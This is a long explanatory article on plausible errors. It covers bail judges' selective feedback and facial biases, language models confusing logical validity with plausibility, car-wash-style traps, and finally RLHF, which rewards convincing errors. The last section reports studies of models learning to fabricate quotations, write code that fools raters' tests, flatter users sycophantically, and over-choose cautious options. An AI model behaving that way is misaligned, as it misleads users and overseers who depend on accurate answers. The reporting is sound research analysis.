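Experience makes people better at some jobs. Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires a situation with regular patterns and the feedback people need to learn them. Chess players who play badly lose, and an anaesthetist who gives the wrong dose usually finds out within minutes, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may never hear about it.

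Bail decisions are a well-studied case of poor feedback. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, typically for two to four months. The judge is supposed to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit another crime if released. For simplicity, the table below covers only missed court dates.

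| | Defendant would have returned to court | Defendant would have missed court |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases** | Judge can see that the release worked out | Judge can see that it didn't |
| **Judge jails** | Judge never learns that jail was unnecessary | Judge never learns that jail prevented a missed date |

In what researchers call the selective labels problem, the outcome (a "label" in machine learning) is available only for cases decided one way. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that defendants without a fixed address almost never come back to court. The judge jails all of them and never learns whether they would have come back, so even thirty years of experience won't correct the belief.

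The feedback is also one-sided. A judge may hear that a defendant they released was dangerous, but won't hear that one they jailed would have stayed out of trouble and appeared for trial. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter.

The problem is widespread outside criminal justice, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and an employer doesn't find out how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Peer reviewers hear little about what they overlooked, so researchers have planted errors in manuscripts to see what reviewers miss.

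Agreement among experts makes the problem of selective labels worse. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes usually assume that every kind of case has some chance of being decided either way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when the experts' decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. If every doctor withdraws life support from a certain kind of coma patient, there are no records of such patients recovering that could show the doctors were wrong.

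Occasionally an outside event reveals how rejected applicants would have performed. In 1979, the medical school of the University of Texas at Houston had already chosen its new class when the state legislature told it to take 50 more students. By then, the applicants still available were near the bottom of the school's interview rankings, and most had not been accepted by any other medical school. *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (DeVaul, Jervey and colleagues, 1987) found no meaningful difference between these students and those chosen first, either in medical school or in their first year of training afterwards.

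The comparison suggests that the interview rankings added very little. It doesn't show that medical schools could admit people at random, because it was small and everyone in it had been strong enough to get an interview. Without the legislature's order, the school would have kept seeing its chosen students succeed and might have credited its interviewers.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

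Courts can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, so Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied decisions that judges had already made. Using New York City arrest records, they trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to return to court. The model used information available at the bail hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record.

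Some of the judges' mistakes were visible without any special method. Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to return to court.

The model is harder to evaluate when it would release someone whom a judge jailed. The defendant might look low-risk from his records, but the judge may have heard him threaten to leave town. Defendants with similar records whom judges released made no such threat, so their outcomes aren't a reliable guide to what he would have done if released.

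Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using differences in leniency between judges:

1. They sorted the judges into groups from the most lenient to the strictest. Cases reach judges almost at random within a given court and period, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average.
2. They took the defendants released by the most lenient judges. The outcome is known for every one of them.
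3. They had the model "jail" the riskiest of these defendants on paper, in order of predicted risk, until the total share in jail matched that of a stricter group of judges.
4. They compared the missed court dates that remained with those among the defendants whom the stricter judges had released.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court, so jailing ten more people has prevented four missed dates. Now suppose the ten extra people to jail are instead those the model rates as riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten missed court, jailing them would leave 11 missed dates, three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done, because the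 lenient judge released all 90.

In the real data, the model could jail roughly half as many extra people as the strictest fifth of judges and still prevent as many missed court dates. The judges were jailing many of the wrong defendants, and this can't be because they knew something the model didn't. If they had, their extra jailings would have prevented more missed court dates than the model's.

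This method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges did, because it has no outcomes for defendants whom even those judges jailed. To simulate a complete policy, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from similar defendants who had been released. In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A court couldn't achieve both reductions in full. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

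The estimates are less well supported than the comparison between judges. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The simulated gains also assume that the court always follows the model, but real judges often overrule such models.

### Mistakes or different aims?

A judge may have good reasons for a decision that looks like a bad prediction. One judge might release a high-risk defendant because jailing her would leave her children without a parent, and another might worry much more about violence than about missed court dates. Both would seem to be making errors if their decisions were measured only by missed dates.

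Kleinberg and colleagues tested this objection for the aims they could measure. Their simulated policies reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities. So the judges probably weren't giving up some accuracy in predicting who would miss court dates to prevent violence or treat racial groups more equally. They may still have had aims that don't appear in the records, such as keeping a family together. Many judges also set an amount of bail rather than choosing directly between jail and release, and the defendant goes to jail if he can't pay it.

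Not all of the judges' mistakes came from a shared bias. Some came from day-to-day inconsistency, so a model trained to imitate the judges can make better decisions than they do, because it learns their usual policy without the inconsistency. But *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) also cites evidence that many judges give too much weight to the current charge. This error is plausible because someone arrested for a serious offence sounds more dangerous than someone arrested for a minor one, whatever the rest of their record shows.

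Fear of blame may explain some of the remaining strictness. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could no longer be held solely responsible if a release went wrong. If so, the judges had been strict to protect themselves, not necessarily because they had misjudged the risk to the public, and more accurate predictions alone wouldn't have changed that.

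Courts may be cautious about psychiatric patients for similar reasons. *Understanding psychiatric-legal disagreements in not criminally responsible on account of mental disorder* used a statistical model to predict when courts would depart from a psychiatrist's advice. A request for release by the defence lawyer made the model more likely to predict disagreement, even though the lawyer and the psychiatrist made similar recommendations in about three-quarters of cases. The paper attributes this to the courts' aversion to risk. Patients whom a court keeps in hospital can't show they would have been safe outside, so this caution also gets little correction.

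### A bias that nobody had named

Researchers have found that judges' decisions vary with things that should be irrelevant, including the weather, football results and whether the hearing falls on the defendant's birthday. They had to think of each influence before they could test for it. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted a way to find biases that nobody had thought of.

Researchers trained a model on police photographs from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict which defendants judges would jail, not which would commit a crime. Given one jailed and one released defendant, a model using only their faces would pick out the jailed one about 62% of the time. Judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, but the face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants whose photographs gave the highest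 predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Known features, including race, age, gender, skin colour, attractiveness and how trustworthy a face looks, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the model's predictions. People who looked at the photographs and guessed whom the judges had jailed did only a little better than chance, so they missed most of what the model had detected.

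The model's predictions didn't reveal which facial features they depended on, so Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second procedure to identify and describe them. They altered a photograph by computer to produce two versions of the same face, one that the model predicted judges were more likely to jail and one that it predicted they were less likely to jail. Paid participants looked at many such pairs, guessed which version the model rated more likely to be jailed, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. They then described the difference in their own words, and many named the same feature. A separate group rated real photographs for that feature, and their ratings confirmed that it was related to the model's predictions. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the first feature held constant to find a second.

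The first feature was how well-groomed the defendant looked, and the second was how heavy or round the face was. Judges jailed the most well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the least well-groomed quarter, and defendants with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than those with the least heavy faces. Even people who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known that either feature was linked to judges' decisions.

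Judges asked about their biases would probably not have mentioned the shape of a defendant's face. Their colleagues couldn't have pointed it out either, because they hadn't noticed it. No single decision would have looked strange, since a defendant's file nearly always contains something that could justify jail.

The study doesn't establish that grooming or face shape causes judges to jail people. Both could be correlated with something else that judges see in court, although Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that they were just proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. In a laboratory experiment, they randomly altered the photographs and asked ordinary people to act as judges. Given the same criminal record, participants were more likely to choose jail for the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced versions. This shows that the features can influence a decision, but the participants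 weren't judges and their decisions had no real consequences.

A correlation between defendants' appearance and judges' decisions doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since appearance might carry real information about risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked for this and tentatively concluded that the influence of the face probably reflects judicial error. To find out whether facial features sway real judges, researchers would need to vary them while keeping the rest of the case the same, as they do when they send employers matched job applications.

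## How language models confuse plausible with correct

Like people, language models tend to accept an argument when its conclusion sounds true. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2024) tested people and several models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written logic problems. People and models both judged syllogisms more accurately when the logically correct answer matched common knowledge.

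The effect was much weaker on easy problems. Asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models usually gave the logical answer (seas are smaller than puddles), and Lampinen and colleagues found no clear effect of content on accuracy. People and models also tended to fail on the same syllogisms, so someone who asks a model to check an argument may find that it misses the same errors they did.

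### A test with 1,280 syllogisms

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this content effect in ten fairly small models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and Google's Gemma 3. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had a plausible conclusion, meaning one that is true in the real world, and half had an implausible one. Here is a valid argument with an implausible conclusion:

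> All canines are cats.
>
> All canines are dogs.
>
> Therefore, some dogs are cats.

In one condition, the models could reply only "valid" or "invalid". In the other, they wrote a chain of thought first. Qwen2.5-32B scored as follows when it answered straight away:

| Percentage correct | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 100% | 60.92% |
| **Invalid argument** | 67.50% | 98.04% |

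The content effect, CE, is the average of two differences in accuracy:

CE = ½ × (Δ for valid arguments + Δ for invalid arguments)

For valid arguments, Δ is the accuracy with plausible conclusions minus the accuracy with implausible ones. For invalid arguments it is the other way round, because there an implausible conclusion points to the right answer. For Qwen2.5-32B:

Δ for valid arguments = 1.0000 − 0.6092 = 0.3908

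Δ for invalid arguments = 0.9804 − 0.6750 = 0.3054

CE = ½ × (0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348

A CE of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference to the model's judgements, and a CE of 1 means that they depend on plausibility alone. The students Evans and colleagues tested in 1983 would score about 0.47, although they saw different syllogisms.

The table shows all ten models. The two middle columns split the effect into its parts, in percentage points, for models that answered straight away.

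| Model | CE, answer only | Δ, valid | Δ, invalid | CE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 71 | 12 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 60 | 12 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 39 | 31 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 29 | 10 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 29 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 36 | 6 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 6 | 6 | 0.064 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 28 | 15 | 0.104 |
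| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | 16 | 10 | −0.006 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 24 | 12 | 0.021 |

(For Qwen3-14B with chain of thought, the paper's appendix gives 0.017 instead of 0.014.)

Writing out the reasoning first removed most of the effect in every model except Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect to begin with and showed no improvement.

Belief changed the 1983 students' accuracy by 33 points on valid arguments and 61 on invalid ones, so their main mistake was accepting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed. Nine of the ten models mainly made the opposite mistake, rejecting valid arguments for conclusions that sounded false. Even so, Qwen2.5-32B accepted almost a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and only 2% of those with implausible ones.

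### "Valid" and "plausible" inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. You can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers looked for directions in that space that correspond to "valid" and "plausible":

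1. They ran the model on the syllogisms and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it answered.
2. They averaged the activations for all the arguments that the model called valid, and separately for all those it called invalid. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the "valid" direction.
3. They did the same with single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", which the model had to call true or false. This gives the "plausible" direction.
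4. They repeated the procedure at every layer.

They sorted the examples by the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, to find out what the model treats as valid or true.

The researchers tested whether these directions affect the model's answers by changing its activations as it ran. They added the "valid" direction when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every answer when done in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, but had almost no effect in the early layers.

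The directions for "valid" and "plausible" were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the researchers studied most closely. With a similarity of 0.5, each step towards "plausible" is also half a step towards "valid". The "valid" direction had little in common with the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements, with similarities between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap isn't just a result of asking similar-looking questions.

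The overlap also affects the models' answers. When the researchers pushed models along the "plausible" direction while they judged syllogisms, nine of the ten models reversed more than three-quarters of their validity judgements at one or more layers. Pushing along the "valid" direction also changed which statements the models called true. Across combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 higher for each extra 0.1 of similarity between the two directions.

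However, this can't be the whole explanation, because chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect while the two directions stayed about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this open. In their plots, activations for "valid" and "invalid" lie further apart after the model has written out its reasoning, so plausibility may still influence the model but no longer enough to change its answer.

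The researchers also tried to remove the bias directly. They averaged a model's activations over all the syllogisms, regardless of its answers, and subtracted the average over all the true-or-false statements. The resulting debiasing vector captures the difference between the two tasks. While the model judged syllogisms, they added 1.5 times this vector to its activations, which should push it towards assessing logic rather than truth.

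In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. Qwen3-14B seemed to benefit more, with its content effect falling from 0.213 to 0.043 and its accuracy rising from 86.5% to 96.7%. But the paper reports the same accuracy, 96.70%, for this model with chain of thought, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose which layer to change by seeing which one worked best, so the method might not work as well on new problems.

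Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the two directions overlap because of the training data. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so the data contains few valid arguments with false conclusions.

### Walking to the car wash

Plausible errors also appear in practical advice. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

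In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post for the AI company Opper, Wunderlich (2026) reports asking each model the question once and then ten more times. On the first attempt, 11 models gave the correct answer, "drive", but only five did so in all ten repeats. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive", which means many people also got it wrong. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on its first attempt, but justified its answer with the bizarre claim that producing the food that fuels a walker pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

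A model can answer "drive" for the wrong reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared trips to a car wash, where driving is always right, with trips to a coffee shop, where the right choice depends on the distance. A model that understood the problem would choose "drive" for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The purpose of the car wash trip pushed every model towards "drive", but six of the seven still preferred "walk" at short range and switched only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Someone who tested those six with a car wash 5 kilometres away would have seen only correct answers.

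### Impossible tasks

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions inspired by the car-wash problem. Each asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The questions contain an average of about six prices, times or other numbers, which can lead the model to start calculating. Another language model judged whether each answer avoided the trap.

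| Model | Pointed out the problem and declined | Noticed the problem early but went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% |
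| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

In nearly all the remaining answers, the model carried out the task without objecting or objected only after doing the calculations. Models did worse on questions with more numbers. All 12 models failed the same 207 questions, so asking a second model would not have exposed those errors.

These scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote questions to hide the trap better and kept the ones that a strong model got wrong. They used four of the models in the table (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) to help select the questions, which may have lowered those models' scores.

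Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary common sense but don't apply it while working on a task. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with it, and asked those models about the underlying fact on its own. The models got more than 90% of these questions right, but they had already shown that they knew the fact by noticing the problem. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and it provides little evidence about cases where the answer never mentioned a problem.

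Instructing models to check first whether the task is possible raised their scores substantially. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Researchers also need tasks that can be done to find out whether the instruction improves a model's judgement.

### When the hidden condition doesn't apply

Li and colleagues built such a test, called CORE-100, from 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version of each scenario, an unstated condition rules out the tempting option, and in the other a small edit removes the condition. A person who wants to wash a car has to drive to the car wash, for example, but a person who only wants to buy a gift card there can walk. In one pair, the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Human raters had agreed on the right choice for every version. These are the results for five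 of the ten models:

| | Followed the condition when it applied | Followed it when it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The first column alone makes Claude Opus 4.6 look perfect, yet it also chose the cautious option in 18% of cases that didn't call for it. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real condition. (The human figures are slightly flattering, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.)

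The models also still make the original kind of error. They chose correctly only 73% of the time on average when something had to be physically present, like the car at the car wash, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of condition. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they correctly chose "drive" 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tried three prompts that might help on four models each. One prompt, for example, asked the model to list what must be true for the plan to work. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling the two versions apart, and the improvement was small. GPT-5.4 became slightly worse at it when it had to list the conditions first, because it chose the cautious option about five percentage points more often in cases that didn't call for it but hardly more often in cases that did.

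A prompt that works in a test may also fail in a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts like those companies use in their products, it was correct in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

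Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a hidden condition applied. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They also copied activations from a run where the prompt stated the condition into one where it didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600, but in GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect. So a model can contain information about the condition without using it, though a classifier like this may also pick up differences in wording.

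Newer models do better on the original question, but progress has been uneven. Wunderlich found that Claude Opus 4.6 got it right ten times out of ten, while every other Claude model tested failed all ten times. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" and GPT-5.5 answered "walk", although each answered only once. The question is also a poor test of new models because it is famous, so its answer may be in their training data. The less familiar questions in SaliTrap and CORE-100 are better evidence that the problem persisted into mid-2026.

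### Popular misconceptions

A model can give a plausible wrong answer because people often write it. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, for example, so a model that has learned to predict what people write may repeat the claim. More training on the same kind of text may not help, because it can make the model better at imitating the mistake.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions about health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects, to test whether language models repeat common false beliefs. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, but they did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar format. This suggests that they did worse on the main test because they had learned the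 misconceptions more thoroughly.

This pattern didn't last. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions before training on human feedback, but much better afterward. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions have been public for years, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. A model that has learned to reject famous myths may also still repeat a mistaken belief that few people have corrected.

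### Bias or a reasonable use of knowledge?

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that all these effects are biases. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for many alleged biases in models is weaker than it looks. He draws on arguments others have used to defend human reasoning.

One of his examples is the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. If the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", the right ones to turn over are "beer" and "16". Lampinen and colleagues found that several models also did better with realistic rules. Knowing how the world works helped the models reach the right answer, so it would be odd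 to count this against them.

In a summary for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, Thorstad is optimistic about models but willing to accept that some well-supported biases are real and harmful.

The syllogism results are harder to defend, but they can be partly defended. Suppose that in ordinary writing 10% of valid arguments and 40% of invalid ones have a false conclusion. A false conclusion is then useful evidence that an argument is invalid, because it is four times as common among invalid arguments. A true conclusion is much weaker evidence of validity, because 90% of valid arguments have one, as do 60% of invalid ones. A model that relied on these patterns would err mostly by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, as nine of the ten models did.

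But this defence fails once the model has the premises. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, and "all canines are cats" is obviously false. A model that used all of its knowledge would trace the false conclusion to that premise and still judge the argument valid. The prompt also told the models to say "valid" if the conclusion followed from the premises. Most of them could do this, as their answers showed when they wrote out their reasoning first.

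Here, "bias" means only that a habit causes errors in the same direction, even if the habit is reasonable in general. Walking is good advice for almost any errand 50 metres away, and a model that had never heard of car washes could hardly do better than to recommend it. But the models know what a car wash is for, so they have the prior knowledge they need. Their mistake is to use the part that the question triggers most easily and neglect the part that matters.

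## How training on human approval favours convincing errors

Language models pick up many plausible errors from the text they learn to predict, and RLHF can add more because raters approve some wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. Raters approve a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability q, which is 1 minus their detection rate. Then

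Expected approval = approval from correct answers + approval from wrong answers

Expected approval = p × a + (1 − p) × q

Training can increase this total by making the model right more often, which raises p, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises q. In this invented example, both lead to the same approval:

| | Accuracy (p) | Correct answers approved (a) | Wrong answers approved (q) | Expected approval |
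|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| **Model becomes more accurate** | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| **Model becomes more convincing** | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A developer who looks only at the ratings sees an improvement of 15 points either way.

Convincing errors also weaken the incentive to be right. If raters approve 90% of correct answers, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one adds an average of 0.5 approvals when they approve 40% of wrong answers, but only 0.2 when they approve 70%. If raters approved wrong answers as often as correct ones, improving accuracy would not increase approval.

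The gain from raising q depends on how often the model is wrong. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same rise from 40% to 70% would add only 1.5 points of approval. The incentive is strongest on hard tasks, because the model is wrong more often on them and raters usually have the most trouble checking the answers.

Training on human approval makes the features of approved answers more common, and one of those features is sounding right. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

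### The first direct test

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real raters. They trained two small models, one for each task:

- **Reading questions.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
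- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three reward signals. The oracle reward is for correct answers, which are what developers want. The human reward is approval from raters who are short of time. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward. RLHF normally uses the training reward because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

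The imitation is usually a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. For the reading questions, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, based on votes from a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming tasks, code earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

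| | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Detection rate, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, task-specific reward** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% | 6.0 points |
| **Reading, general reward** | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 9.4 points |
| **Programming** | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% | 14.3 points |

(The detection rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

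Accuracy hardly changed, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They were still making an effort, as they used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and after RLHF they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before.

After RLHF, the model's wrong answers no longer had the flaws that used to make them easier to spot. Before RLHF, one argument began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. Afterwards, the model argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. For a question about open-access journals, it fabricated quotations full of economic figures, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

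After RLHF, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the crash-prone lines that raters look for first. They also passed the raters' own tests, which the model had never seen in training. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test, which made its error easier to catch.

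Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the oracle reward. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. On the reading questions, the models' arguments became unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and raters often said they were unsure.

### A failed replication

The reading experiment has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model received it. They used GPT-4o to check the cut passages and found that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage.

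A reward model in that position can't distinguish a correct argument from an equally persuasive wrong one. In the formula, a equals q and accuracy earns no reward, so training could only teach persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original setup, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a newer model and had it write a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

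*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They answer that many companies also cut long inputs. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This fairly describes some training, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

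The experiment is good evidence of what training does when the grader can't check the answers, but poor evidence of how large the effect is when the grader can. Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing, which could happen even as accuracy improved.

The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

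A more recent experiment shows that models can learn to fabricate when doing so increases their reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's beliefs. After this training, the models produced more than four times as many fabrications per game as before. Developers don't normally reward persuasion so directly, so this result is also weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

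### Length and confidence

Training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including four of the best available, for several such biases.

To test for length bias, the researchers wrote a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer for each of a set of school maths problems. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. The oldest of the five models did little better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one, because their developers had overcorrected when trying to remove the preference for length.

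All five models penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. They therefore rewarded the model for leaving out the doubt that might prompt a reader to check the answer.

Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding the direction in a reward model's activations that corresponds to length or hedging and removing it. Overall accuracy on a standard test barely changed. A similar correction for stated confidence had mixed results. In one model, it raised the correlation between the confidence the model rewarded and whether the answer was correct from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, where the correlation started higher, it cut it from 0.35 to 0.13.

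Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that length bias and excessive agreement with the user occupy nearly the same region inside a reward model, and that training a model to exploit either one increases both.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of telling the truth. The errors it produces are especially hard for the user to catch because they confirm what the user already believes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

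Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
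| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

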